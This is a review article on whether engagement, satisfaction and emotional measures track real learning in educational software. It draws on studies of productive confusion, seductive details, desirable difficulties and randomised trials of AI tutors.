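# Engagement and Emotion as Measures of Learning: Productive Confusion and the Limits of Engagement Rewards

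## What counts as engagement, affect and learning, and how is each measured?

Nearly all educational software, from arithmetic drills to conversational tutors, records data such as minutes spent and problems tried, and some also estimates how students feel. Researchers and companies group these records under engagement, a loose word for a student's involvement in learning, and many of them take high engagement as a sign that students are learning. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested that assumption for decades. Whether it is true matters in practice because developers can now train software to raise engagement directly.

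When a twelve-year-old spends forty minutes on fractions in a school maths program, the software might have logged the time, about 300 clicks, 24 correct answers out of 30, nine hint requests, and her rating of four stars out of five by the end of the session. It may also have video of her face if the laptop's camera was on. These records can't establish whether she will be able to add two fractions next month without hints, or recognise that a question about mixing paint involves fractions. Finding out requires testing her later, partly on problems unlike those she practised.

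### Learning and performance

Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. Performance is how well a person does during practice, possibly with help, and the girl's 24 right answers measure it. Learning is a lasting change in what a person knows or can do, which shows later and without help. In *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of experiments on physical skills and verbal memory, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as change that supports retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) explain retention as keeping knowledge over weeks, months or years. Transfer means using that knowledge on problems or in situations unlike those of practice.

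The distinction between performance and learning matters because the two do not always rise together. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, this last group made as many errors as the rats that got nothing. Once the food appeared, its errors dropped at once to about the level of the rats that had always been fed there, so it must have been learning the layout during the days without food. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a similar result from a 1969 study in which people practised climbing a ladder. Those who rested little climbed fewer rungs during training than those who rested a lot, but caught up on a later test, when the tiredness had gone. Practice scores can also overstate learning. Repeating one thing over and over usually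 raises scores during practice, but spreading the practice out usually leaves people remembering more.

Researchers measure learning with tests that are separate from practice. A pretest measures what students know before instruction, a posttest measures what they know after it, and the difference is the learning gain. A student who starts at 90 out of 100 has less room to gain than one who starts at 40, so some studies divide the gain by the number of points the student could have gained. A delayed test, given days or weeks later, measures retention, and transfer problems test whether students can apply what they learned to new problems.

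The design of the pretest and posttest affects how their scores should be read. In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied 113 undergraduates who used a program that teaches logic proofs. The pretest had two problems. The posttest had six, of which two matched the pretest in form and four tested transfer. A comparison group, for which the program picked training tasks at random, averaged 70.2 before training and 65.7 after it. Their average fell because the posttest was harder, not because they had forgotten logic. The effect of task selection is therefore better judged by comparing their posttest average with that of a group whose tasks an algorithm chose, which started at 70.7 and finished at 72.5. However, the score combined accuracy with speed and shortness of proof, and accuracy alone did not differ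 significantly between the groups. The posttest was also the program's last level, right after training, so it did not measure retention over weeks.

To judge whether a gap of 6.8 points is large, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. Scores on the logic posttest problems had an SD of about 22 points, so the gap is roughly 0.3 SD. An effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about its 62nd percentile. Using SDs lets researchers compare a trial scored out of 100 with one that used a national exam, but an effect on an easy test given the same afternoon is still not equivalent to an effect of the same size on a hard test given a month later.

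### Three kinds of engagement

The term "engagement" is even broader than "learning". *School Engagement* (Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, 2004) sorted a large and varied literature into behavioural, emotional and cognitive engagement, and much later work has kept these categories.

Behavioural engagement is observable activity. In a school this includes following the rules, attending, asking questions and joining clubs. In software it includes only what a log can record, such as time spent, clicks, messages sent and tasks completed. Emotional engagement covers students' feelings about the work, the teacher and the school, from interest to anxiety. The girl's four stars are a crude measure of satisfaction, which is part of emotional engagement. Cognitive engagement is the mental work a student does on the material, such as explaining it, comparing it with something she already knows, or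 solving a problem. Fredricks and colleagues complain that researchers count effort as both behaviour and cognition, although getting a worksheet done and trying to understand it are different kinds of effort.

A student can show one kind of engagement without another. D'Mello (2021), in *Improving student engagement in and with digital learning technologies*, imagines several pupils in one maths course. Rafael attends every class, takes detailed notes, always does his homework and never speaks. Marcus plays maths games in his spare time, but he finds the class too easy, passes the time by looking for mistakes in what his teacher says, and abandons his homework for social media. Rafael would score much higher than Marcus on completed homework, but Marcus might score higher on a questionnaire about enthusiasm for maths. Neither measure would establish who is thinking harder about the subject.

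Questionnaires are the most common instrument and are cheap, but students answer them by different standards. D'Mello notes that for one student, being engaged in maths means doing five hours of homework a day, while for another it means turning up. Classroom observers avoid that problem, but they are expensive, cannot follow students home, and see only outward behaviour. Fredricks and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which observers judged whether students were on task and researchers then interviewed the students. Some who had looked on task said they had not been thinking about the material, while many who had looked off task had been relating the new ideas to things they already knew. Software logs also record only behaviour, so thirty seconds without a click may be hard thought or a chat with a neighbour.

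*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) is a well-known attempt to infer students' thinking from what they do with the material, rather than how much they do. It is named after the four modes of engagement it distinguishes: interactive, constructive, active and passive.

- In the passive mode she reads it through and does nothing else.
- In the active mode she handles the material, for instance by underlining the sentences she thinks important.
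- In the constructive mode she produces something the chapter does not contain, such as notes in her own words.
- In the interactive mode she and a partner ask and answer questions about the chapter.

A student is in the constructive mode when her output goes beyond what she was given. For example, drawing a diagram for a worked physics solution that had none is constructive, while copying a diagram from the solution is only active. Chi and Wylie predict that learning increases with each step from passive to interactive. They add that students count as engaged in many studies of educational software when they are merely looking at the screen and paying attention, which is the lowest mode in this scheme.

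ICAP still infers cognitive engagement from visible behaviour. Chi and Wylie call overt behaviour a good indicator though "far from perfect", and they grant that a student who sits and listens may be processing a lecture deeply. *Questioning Central Assumptions of the ICAP Framework* goes further and calls it problematic to infer from behaviour whether students are likely to learn. How to classify an activity is also open to argument. Tithi and colleagues built ICAP into their logic program and labelled solitary problem solving as interactive because the program checks each step. This is a looser reading of the interactive mode than Chi and Wylie's, which they illustrate with arguments and discussions between partners.

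### Affect

Affect is a person's emotional state at a given moment, such as boredom, confusion or delight. Many researchers prefer this term to "emotion" because psychologists disagree about whether confusion is an emotion. In *I Feel Your Pain*, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish these momentary states from moods, which stay in the background, and from traits, such as a hostile person's readiness to get angry. They also think affect is unlikely to cause learning directly. Instead, it influences learning through thinking. For example, anxious students do worse because fear of failure occupies working memory, the limited mental space needed for the problem.

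Engaged concentration, which some studies call flow, is absorption in a task. *Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) attributes confusion to a mismatch between new information and what a person already knows. Confusion often accompanies an impasse, where the learner doesn't know enough to take the next step. Productive confusion is confusion about the material itself that the learner works on and at least partly resolves. Unresolved confusion, which some authors call hopeless confusion, persists because the learner lacks the knowledge, help or motivation to resolve it.

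Students seldom say what they are feeling. D'Mello and Graesser searched 1,167 student responses from 28 sessions with AutoTutor, a program that teaches by conversation, and found only one explicit statement of feeling ("I'm confused"), although video showed many emotional episodes. Researchers therefore ask students at intervals how they feel, ask them afterwards while playing back a recording of their face and screen, or send in trained observers. To measure affect at scale, they build affect detectors, models that estimate affect from faces, body signals, language or software logs. *Emotional Learning Analytics* (D'Mello, 2017) describes one for ASSISTments, an online maths program for schools. Observers recorded the affect of 229 students working in school computer labs, and an algorithm then learned to predict those labels from hint requests, response times and results. Such a detector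 estimates an observer's judgment, which is itself based on outward signs of what the student feels.

*A Selective Meta-Analysis on the Relative Incidence of Discrete Affective States* (D'Mello, 2013) pooled 24 studies to compare how often 14 affective states occur. The studies covered 1,740 learners in five countries, from middle-school pupils to adults, who used tutoring systems, educational games and other software. Each state received a score for its frequency relative to the others. Zero means it occurred about as often as the other states, and a positive number means it occurred more often.

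| State | Relative frequency |
|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | 2.5 |
| Boredom | 0.19 |
| Confusion | 0.12 |
| Curiosity | −0.10 |
| Happiness | −0.13 |
| Frustration | somewhat less frequent than confusion |
| Surprise, delight, anxiety, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, contempt | −0.78 to −6.5 |

Engaged concentration was frequent and the states in the bottom row were rare across the studies. The figures for the states in between varied widely between studies, so the small differences among boredom, confusion and curiosity should be given little weight. This variation depended more on who judged the affect (students or observers) and on the setting (classroom or laboratory) than on how advanced the software was, so the figures partly reflect how the studies were done. The table still supports the view that confusion is ordinary when people learn with computers. It is also ordinary with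 human tutors. In 50 hours of recorded sessions with expert tutors, which D'Mello and Graesser also discuss, confusion made up a third of all the emotions that coders noted.

### Adaptive systems and what they aim at

An adaptive system is software that chooses the next task, hint or message based on what it has observed of the learner. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. A teacher could write a simple policy by hand, such as showing a worked example after two wrong answers in a row. Developers can also have an algorithm find the policy from data, but they must then supply a reward signal, which is a number the algorithm maximizes by adjusting the policy.

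The logic program illustrates these parts. Before each training problem, one version took in 74 measurements of the student, including accuracy on each rule of logic, time taken and hints requested. It then picked one of three tasks: a proof to build alone, a proof with some justifications missing, or a finished proof with errors to find and fix. The reward was the student's test score, reduced for slow work. Tithi and colleagues trained the policy on records of 103 earlier students. It came to choose the proofs with missing justifications 60% of the time and the proofs with errors only 4% of the time, compared with 27% and 33% under random choice. The policy learned this preference from the reward and the data, so a different reward might have given the same students quite different lessons. The preference also ran against a simple reading of ICAP, which would favor finding and fixing errors,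 a constructive task, over supplying missing justifications, an active one.

A test score at the end of a course is a proxy for what students will know next year. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier or faster to obtain. Minutes of use and star ratings are less direct proxies for the same knowledge. D'Mello observes that technology companies often equate engagement with logins and clicks, which capture some behaviour but provide little information about thought or feeling.

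Developers still have understandable reasons for using activity measures. The log already exists and covers every user, so adding another measure takes almost no extra work. Clicks also suit an algorithm that learns from the results of its choices, because it needs a great many results and a click arrives within seconds of the choice that prompted it. A delayed test takes up lesson time, comes weeks later, and misses the students who have left.

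Students can't learn from a program they don't open. Online courses that enrol millions of people have serious trouble with dropout, and D'Mello treats engagement as a precondition of meaningful learning. In support, he cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 19,052 students, in which boredom had a correlation of −0.24 with academic results, meaning that more bored students tended to do somewhat worse. A correlation of that size accounts for about 6% of the variation in results, and it leaves open whether boredom lowers results or students who are already lost become bored. If a student never signs in, usage data are enough to conclude that the program taught her nothing. They are much less useful for comparing two students who each spent forty minutes on it, and most of an adaptive system's choices concern students who are already using it.

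## Do students who are more active learn more?

More engaged students usually get better results. *Relationships Between Student Engagement and Academic Achievement* (Lei, Cui and Zhou, 2018) pooled 69 studies with 196,473 participants and found a positive correlation between the two. *Student Engagement and Its Association With Academic Achievement and Subjective Well-Being* (Wong and colleagues, 2024) found the same across 137 studies. The overall correlations are around 0.3, so engagement accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in results. A teacher who predicted pupils' marks from engagement alone would do better than by guessing, but would still get many of them badly wrong.

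A correlation across students doesn't show that making a student more active would teach her more. Students who already know more maths find the exercises less painful, so they may do more of them. Ambitious students may log in more often and also revise more on paper, which the software doesn't record. Good marks can make a student more willing to work. Some schools also count attendance and homework towards marks, so part of the correlation comes from how the marks are calculated.

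In 2025–26, 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor that helps by text, drawing and speech. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that students who solved more than 50 problems over the year scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used the site less or not at all. She warns that the heavier users may have been keener to practise and might have scored higher even without Goblins. Their teachers may have differed too, since some assigned the site to whole classes and others skipped it.

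Randomised trials can deal with much of this, but researchers can't randomly assign students to be diligent. They can randomly assign something that may change how active students are, such as a new tool or a person who sits beside them, and then measure both activity and learning. If both rise, the extra activity may be the reason, though the tool or person could also have helped in some other way.

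### What the activity consists of

An hour of activity can be spent solving problems or watching someone else solve them. In *Learning Is Not a Spectator Sport*, Koedinger and colleagues (2015) used data from an online psychology course to compare doing interactive exercises with watching videos or reading. They estimated that one SD more of doing exercises brought more than six times the learning benefit of one SD more of watching or reading. Students chose how to study, so keener students may have done more exercises. The researchers used statistical methods meant to separate cause from correlation, which strengthen the case that the exercises caused the extra learning but don't settle it. If the estimate is even roughly right, a log that adds video minutes to exercise minutes combines activities that differ greatly in how much they help students learn.

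Completing exercises doesn't guarantee learning either, because students can do it without thinking the problems through. Many tutoring programs offer a series of hints, the last of which contains the answer. A student can click through to that hint and copy it, or type 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program accepts a number. Researchers call this gaming the system. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker and colleagues (2004) compared gaming with other off-task behaviour they observed in classes that used a maths tutoring program. Gaming was much more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behaviour was. Students who frequently gamed the system scored substantially lower on the posttest than students who never did, even after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge. Yet the program's log shows many clicks and completed problems for a student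 who games, so that student looks more active than one who chats with a neighbour.

Honest effort can also fail to produce learning. Some programs keep giving a student problems on a skill until the student masters it, which works only if the program provides enough help. In *Wheel-Spinning*, Beck and Gong (2013) studied students for whom this approach fails. They defined mastery as three correct answers in a row, and classified students who had not achieved this within ten problems as wheel-spinning. In both programs they examined, students who did not master a skill quickly would probably never master it. Because these programs give the most problems on a skill to the students who are failing to learn it, more practice can be a sign of less knowledge.

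The pattern of students' activity might be a better guide to learning than the amount. Lyu, Li and Yang tested this in *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026), using EdNet, a public collection of logs from a platform for practising for the TOEIC, an English test. They took 5,000 learners who had each answered at least 50 questions and used an algorithm to group those who were similar on nine measures, such as the share of their actions that were videos and how often they revised an answer. About 65% fell into a group near the average. The rest fell into four more distinct groups, whose members read a lot, watched a lot of video, often revised their answers, or were quick to attempt problems.

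Lyu and colleagues tested whether study styles predicted anything by splitting each learner's history in half by number of questions. They formed new groups using only the first half, then looked at what happened in the second.

| Outcome in the second half | Share of variation that early study style accounted for |
|---|---|
| Staying active across later sessions | 10.6% |
| Completing items | 2.1% |
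| Accuracy on questions answered at the first attempt without help | 0.3% |

The link between learners' early habits and their accuracy was too weak to distinguish from chance. When the researchers grouped learners only by how much they practised, the groups accounted for 0.1% of the variation in accuracy. Early habits on this platform therefore helped somewhat to predict who would keep practising, but hardly helped to predict who would answer correctly.

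Several limits affect how far this result generalises. The study measured accuracy on the last 20 unaided questions inside the app, with no outside exam, and it measured learners' level rather than how much they had gained. About two fifths of the 5,000 learners had too few unaided answers to score. Everyone in the sample was fairly active, so it leaves out the people for whom inactivity is most obviously the problem. Consistent with what Koedinger and colleagues found, the video-heavy learners were 12.7 percentage points less accurate than the large average group after adjustment for question difficulty (95% interval: 4.2 to 20.9 points). But they made up only 3.4% of the sample, and this was one comparison among many.

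### Interest in the wrong thing

Similarly, students can be more emotionally engaged without learning more. Textbook and lesson writers often add vivid stories or facts to hold attention. Psychologists call these additions seductive details when they are interesting but irrelevant to what the lesson explains.

In *Increased Interestingness of Extraneous Details in a Multimedia Science Presentation Leads to Decreased Learning*, Mayer and colleagues (2008) tested the effect of interesting but irrelevant details in a lesson on how a cold virus infects the body. Every student received the same six-step explanation and six extra details. For one group, the details were mostly about the role of viruses in sex or death. For the other, they were duller facts and health tips. Giving both groups extra details made the effect of interest easier to isolate. The two groups remembered the explanation about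 equally well, but the group with the duller details did 0.80 SD better at using it to solve new problems. A second experiment, on digestion, found a gap of 0.86 SD.

In *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage*, Harp and Mayer (1998) used a text about lightning to investigate why seductive details harm learning. The details might distract readers from the important sentences or interrupt the chain of explanation, but neither highlighting the main points nor adding signposts removed the harm. Moving the details from the start of the text to the end did reduce it. Harp and Mayer concluded that early details call up the wrong background knowledge, so readers organise the passage around people struck by lightning instead of how lightning forms.

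*Keep It Coherent* (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020) pooled the experiments and estimated the average harm at about a third of a standard deviation, less than half the harm in the cold-virus experiment. Most such experiments use short lessons and test people soon afterwards, so they can't rule out that an entertaining course keeps some students enrolled who would otherwise leave. They do show that interest in a lesson can't replace interest in its subject matter.

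### Trials that measured activity and learning together

The broadest recent trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 7,200 students in 55 university classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, optimisation and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools. Nineteen classes had coaching agents that questioned students about their reasoning, 18 had tutors for practice and exam preparation, and eight had role-play with simulated clients or organisations. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to introduce their tools at once or wait a term.

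They compared each class's results with those from earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor, then compared the changes in the two groups. Learning, measured by scores on supervised exams taken without AI, rose by 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Engagement changed by −0.07 SD (−0.35 to 0.20), and satisfaction on course evaluations by −0.11 SD (−0.31 to 0.10).

The interval for engagement is too wide to conclude that engagement stayed the same while learning rose. It includes both a fall as large as the estimated gain in learning and a rise of 0.20 SD, which is twice the median effect on achievement that Li and colleagues cite for randomised trials in schools. The intervals for learning and engagement overlap between 0.06 and 0.20 SD, so the data are compatible with both having risen by, say, 0.15 SD. But a rise in recorded engagement of 0.3 SD or more is unlikely.

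Measures of engagement also varied from class to class. One instructor might supply attendance records, another completed homework, and a third page views or time on the course website. Averaging these measures can hide cases where one rises while another falls. For instance, 25 classes built AI tools that helped students find materials and manage deadlines, which could reduce page views among students who still came to every lecture. Attendance records would also not include an hour spent practising with an AI tutor at home.

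The trial therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that exam results can improve without a large rise in the activity that universities usually record. Students may still have worked harder or thought more. In most classes they had to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they received an answer, and page views don't measure that kind of cognitive engagement. The trial was too small to establish which designs worked. The researchers also dropped ten class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term) from the learning analysis because students could have used AI in those exams. This rule was sensible, but they adopted it after the trial had begun.

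Students can also be more active without scoring higher on exams. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor's account of a semester-long experiment, compares a section that could use AI with a morning section that could not and was given other study strategies instead. The students with AI participated more in class and did better on in-class clicker questions, but they did no better on supervised exams or in final grades. With only two sections, a difference in who signs up for morning classes could have affected either result.

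AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, an article from an American think tank, describes a case where activity and learning rose together. A program estimated what each student knew and picked problems of suitable difficulty. Students who used it scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten final exam. They did not complete more problems or receive harder ones, and AEI attributes almost the whole gain to engagement, meaning more time on task, more attempts and better exchanges with the program. That explanation is harder to establish than the exam result, because students decided how much extra effort to make, and those who made the most may have been the ones who would have learned the most anyway. Still, the result is what we would expect if well-chosen problems lead students to spend longer thinking.

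### When activity and grades fall together

Student activity and results fell together in an experiment at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their course websites that answered questions using materials they had selected. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website (posting in discussions, handing in assignments and taking quizzes) by 0.90 SD.

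Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a smaller fall in grades across all courses (0.29 SD), which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Page views and days active on the site also fell. Some of this could be harmless, since a student who asks the assistant when an essay is due doesn't need to open the course page. The drop in assignments and quizzes is harder to explain that way. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were about practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

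In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, disputes the interpretation that students relied on the assistant, did less of the coursework, and learned less as a result. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and around 40% of those had a single session. In most courses, it was essentially unused. Bartanen accepts that random assignment is a strength of the study, but would expect a tool that so few students used to have no measurable effect on the average grade.

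A rough calculation supports him. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, an average fall of 0.37 SD across everyone would require a fall of about 2.5 SD for each user, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to nearly the bottom. Participation would have to fall by 6 SD per user, which is not credible. Either something other than use of the assistant lowered the figures, or the estimates reflect chance differences between the groups.

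Instructors might have changed how they taught once the assistant was available, for example by setting fewer online activities. Chance is also a serious possibility with 15 instructors in each group, since a few with quiz-heavy courses could greatly shift average participation. Palmer (2026) notes in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that students in both groups could also use other AI tools. The university's provost, who commissioned and co-wrote the study, told Palmer that it had produced no "clear findings", and the university has held off on a wider launch.

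Final grades are also a flawed measure of learning because they don't test what a student can do unaided. If the grade includes marks for assignments and quizzes, a student who hands in fewer of them loses marks even if she knows no less. This overlap could account for some of the joint fall in activity and grades.

Li and colleagues attribute the contrast between their positive result and the results of other trials to who designed the tools. Instructors designed the tool in their trial, while administrators or researchers designed the others. The Maryland instructors did have some choice, since they could switch the assistant from giving direct answers to guiding students towards them, but only two had the guiding mode on at the end of the term. The trials also measured learning differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who designed the tool.

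### Tools that students hardly use

Activity matters most clearly among the least active students. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials, led from Stanford University, of an AI platform that teaches reading to young children, most of them from poor families. The trials included 174 pupils in after-school programmes in one district and 181 pupils in two schools in another. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to use the platform either alone or in small groups with a human tutor. The tutors were programme staff in the first district and older pupils in the second. They encouraged the children and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

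All the children were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week, and the company behind the platform recommends at least 30 minutes of use. Among those working alone, 61% in the first district and 53% in the second ever used it. Their weekly average was about two minutes in the first district and five in the second. Those who used it had higher earlier achievement than those who didn't, so in these schools a simple comparison of the two groups would have overstated the software's benefit.

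Human tutors raised use by about one minute a week in the first district and 4.4 minutes in the second. Children read 71% and 80% more stories. These percentages are large because the starting point was low. In the first district, the increase came to about four more stories over the whole programme. Reading scores did not improve. The estimates were slightly negative in both districts (−0.05 and −0.13 SD), though neither was distinguishable from zero.

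Robinson and colleagues calculate that the tutors added a total of about 22 minutes of use in the first district and 98 minutes in the second. So little extra use is unlikely to change reading scores much, so the trials provide little evidence about what the platform would do at the recommended dose. They do show how reports of engagement can mislead, since a company could truthfully advertise an 80% increase in stories read even if reading had not detectably improved.

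The pattern is different when schools build practice into the timetable. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these pupils spent the sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available beside each exercise. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in most schools included other practice software.

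Pupils in the chosen grades averaged 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy. Their maths scores rose by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by 0.08 SD in the second year, when they practised more. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for pupils who attended the sessions for the whole second year. That is a modest but useful gain for a program that cost about $15 per pupil a year.

The AI tutor, Khanmigo, probably contributed little of it. Although 96% of pupils sent it at least one message, the median pupil used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The messages also had little substance.

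| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions, such as a number with no explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Counting messages would give all five types equal weight. The bare answers are hard to interpret, because a pupil who replies "48" may have worked it out carefully or guessed. Only one message in seven contained visible reasoning or a mathematical question.

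The gain per hour was also similar to what earlier research had found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low put it at 0.0072 SD per hour, so ten hours of practice would add about 0.07 SD. The earlier estimates were 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently.

Attendance at the remedial sessions was 94% in both groups, so the pupils on Khan Academy spent no longer on remedial maths than the others. The hourly figure therefore measures how much better an hour of Khan Academy was than whatever the other pupils were doing in that hour, which was often practice on another program. It is evidence for the value of well-matched exercises, but it does not show how much an additional hour of maths would have added.

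Oreopoulos and Low regard low engagement with the AI tutor, Khanmigo, as the main obstacle to better results, but increasing it has proved difficult. Between the autumn and spring of the second year, weekly practice among pupils still in the sessions rose from 42 to 48 minutes, while the number of conversations with the tutor stayed flat. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, and pupils messaged the tutor no more often. Another option is to require pupils to use it. In a separate experiment with a single class, the researchers varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Help from the tutor made pupils more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the benefit was small and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

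## Why can a lesson feel effective and teach less?

Students can sincerely report that they learned more from the lesson that taught them less, so their judgments, like their activity, can be a poor guide to learning. They do know things about a lesson that no log records, such as whether they could follow the explanation. Universities collect these judgments through course evaluations, and software collects them through star ratings.

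### A lecture and a problem-solving class

The best-known demonstration comes from introductory physics at Harvard. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared a polished lecture with an active class in which students worked on problems. They ran the experiment in the twelfth week of the course in two terms, with 149 students in total, and each time randomly split the students into two groups. One group had an active class on static equilibrium (the balance of forces on an object at rest) while the other had a lecture on it. At the next meeting, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Each of the two instructors taught one topic each way, so a difference in their teaching skill could not explain the result.

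Both groups received the same slides, handouts and solutions. The main difference was whether students tried a problem before they saw how to solve it. In the lecture, the instructor solved the sample problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked round asking questions and helping, and then the instructor presented the solution. The instructor still talked for about half of the active class.

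At the end of each class, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test, which a researcher had written without seeing the teaching materials. Students scored 0.46 SD higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 SD lower. A typical student from the active class would therefore have ranked at about the 68th percentile of the lecture group on the test, and at about the 29th on felt learning.

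Readers of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they're learning less!* (2023) raised fair objections to the study. One pointed out that the gain was about one extra correct answer out of 12. Another complained that few real courses consist only of lecturing, and the Harvard course itself normally included some quizzes and questions. Students also took the test straight after class, so it did not measure what they remembered a month later.

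Felt learning and test scores moved in opposite directions when the teaching method changed. This doesn't mean that, within a class, the students who felt they had learned the most had learned the least. But the comparison between methods is the one that matters to anyone who uses ratings to choose a method, and a department that had relied on these students' ratings would have chosen the lecture.

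The gap between feeling and learning appears less consistently in other studies. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports course surveys in which 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. Students were not randomly assigned to these classes, so the classes may have differed in other ways. Allen and Baughman (2016) did randomise tutorial groups in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*. Students who took part in an experiment and analysed their own data knew more and felt more confident than students who were only told about it, but they were no more satisfied. Similarly, exam results rose in the 19-university trial without a detectable change in satisfaction.

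In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more in the active session, unlike the Harvard students. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, although the subject matter also differed.

### Ease mistaken for understanding

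The usual explanation for the Harvard result is fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. People use fluency to judge how well they know something, and it is often a good guide. Someone who finds a page of French easy to read probably knows French. But fluency can mislead when it comes from something else, such as the lecturer's skill. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, compares this to watching a good cooking programme and then failing to make the béchamel sauce at home.

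Conversely, learners may avoid a good study method because they take the effort it demands as a sign that it isn't working. *Familiar Strategies Feel Fluent* calls this the misinterpreted-effort hypothesis.

Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of their students, whose answers fit this explanation. Fifteen found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Ten worried that nobody would correct the mistakes they made in class. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. None complained about group work, though many instructors would have expected them to.

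The statistical evidence for fluency is weaker. Students who agreed that "the instructor was effective at teaching" reported 0.51 SD more felt learning, and once the researchers controlled for this answer, the type of class no longer predicted felt learning. They treat the answer as a measure of fluency because, in further interviews, students understood the question as mainly about clarity, organisation and smooth flow. But students could also call the instructor effective because they feel they have learned a lot, in which case the causation would run the other way.

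Gelman doubts that students misread effort and finds it more plausible that struggling with problems makes them aware of how much they don't know. On his account, students in the active class may have judged themselves quite accurately, while those in the lecture, who never had to solve anything alone, were overconfident. If students misread effort, teachers should explain what effort means, but if repeated failure discourages them, it may help more to end the class with some easier problems, as Gelman proposes. Under either explanation, comparing the two groups' ratings would favour the wrong class.

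### Desirable difficulties

Psychologists have found several study methods that slow people down or cause more mistakes during practice but improve later results. They call these desirable difficulties. Three of the best-studied are spacing, self-testing and interleaving.

Spacing means spreading practice out. In *A dissociation between engagement and learning*, Motz, de Leeuw and colleagues (2017) had students learn 36 Indonesian words from virtual flashcards. Some students saw each word four times in a row, while others also saw each word four times but went through all the other words between repetitions. About a week later, the students with spaced repetitions remembered roughly nine more words in one experiment and seven more in another. Seven is a large difference, since the average across all students in that second experiment was only about ten words.

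Self-testing, which means trying to recall something, feels worse than rereading it because it exposes what the learner has forgotten. Interleaving means mixing different kinds of problem or example, whereas blocking means finishing one kind before starting the next. A maths textbook that gives twenty problems on one formula and then twenty on another uses blocking. Pupils do well during this practice, partly because they already know which formula to use.

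In the first experiment in *On the Difficulty of Mending Metacognitive Illusions* (Yan, Bjork and Bjork, 2016), undergraduates saw six landscape paintings by each of 12 artists, for three seconds each, with the artist's name underneath. The six paintings came in a row for half of the artists (blocked) and were mixed with other artists' work for the rest (interleaved). After 45 seconds of Tetris, the students saw new paintings and chose the artist from a list. They were right 63% of the time for the interleaved artists and 42% for the blocked ones. Mixing the artists probably helped because it drew attention to the differences between their styles.

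During study, however, blocking felt better. After seeing three paintings by an artist, students rated their chance of recognising a new painting by that artist at 62 out of 100 if the artist was blocked, and 52 if the artist was interleaved. Across this experiment and a companion one, 100 people scored higher on the interleaved artists, but even after the test, 75 of them still judged blocking to be more effective.

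Yan and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In one experiment, they told participants their scores under each method and asked them the main reason for the difference. Of the 20 people who had done better with blocking, 12 credited the method. Of the 45 who had done better with interleaving, only 16 credited the method, while 20 said the interleaved artists must have been easier, even though the researchers had matched the two sets of artists for difficulty.

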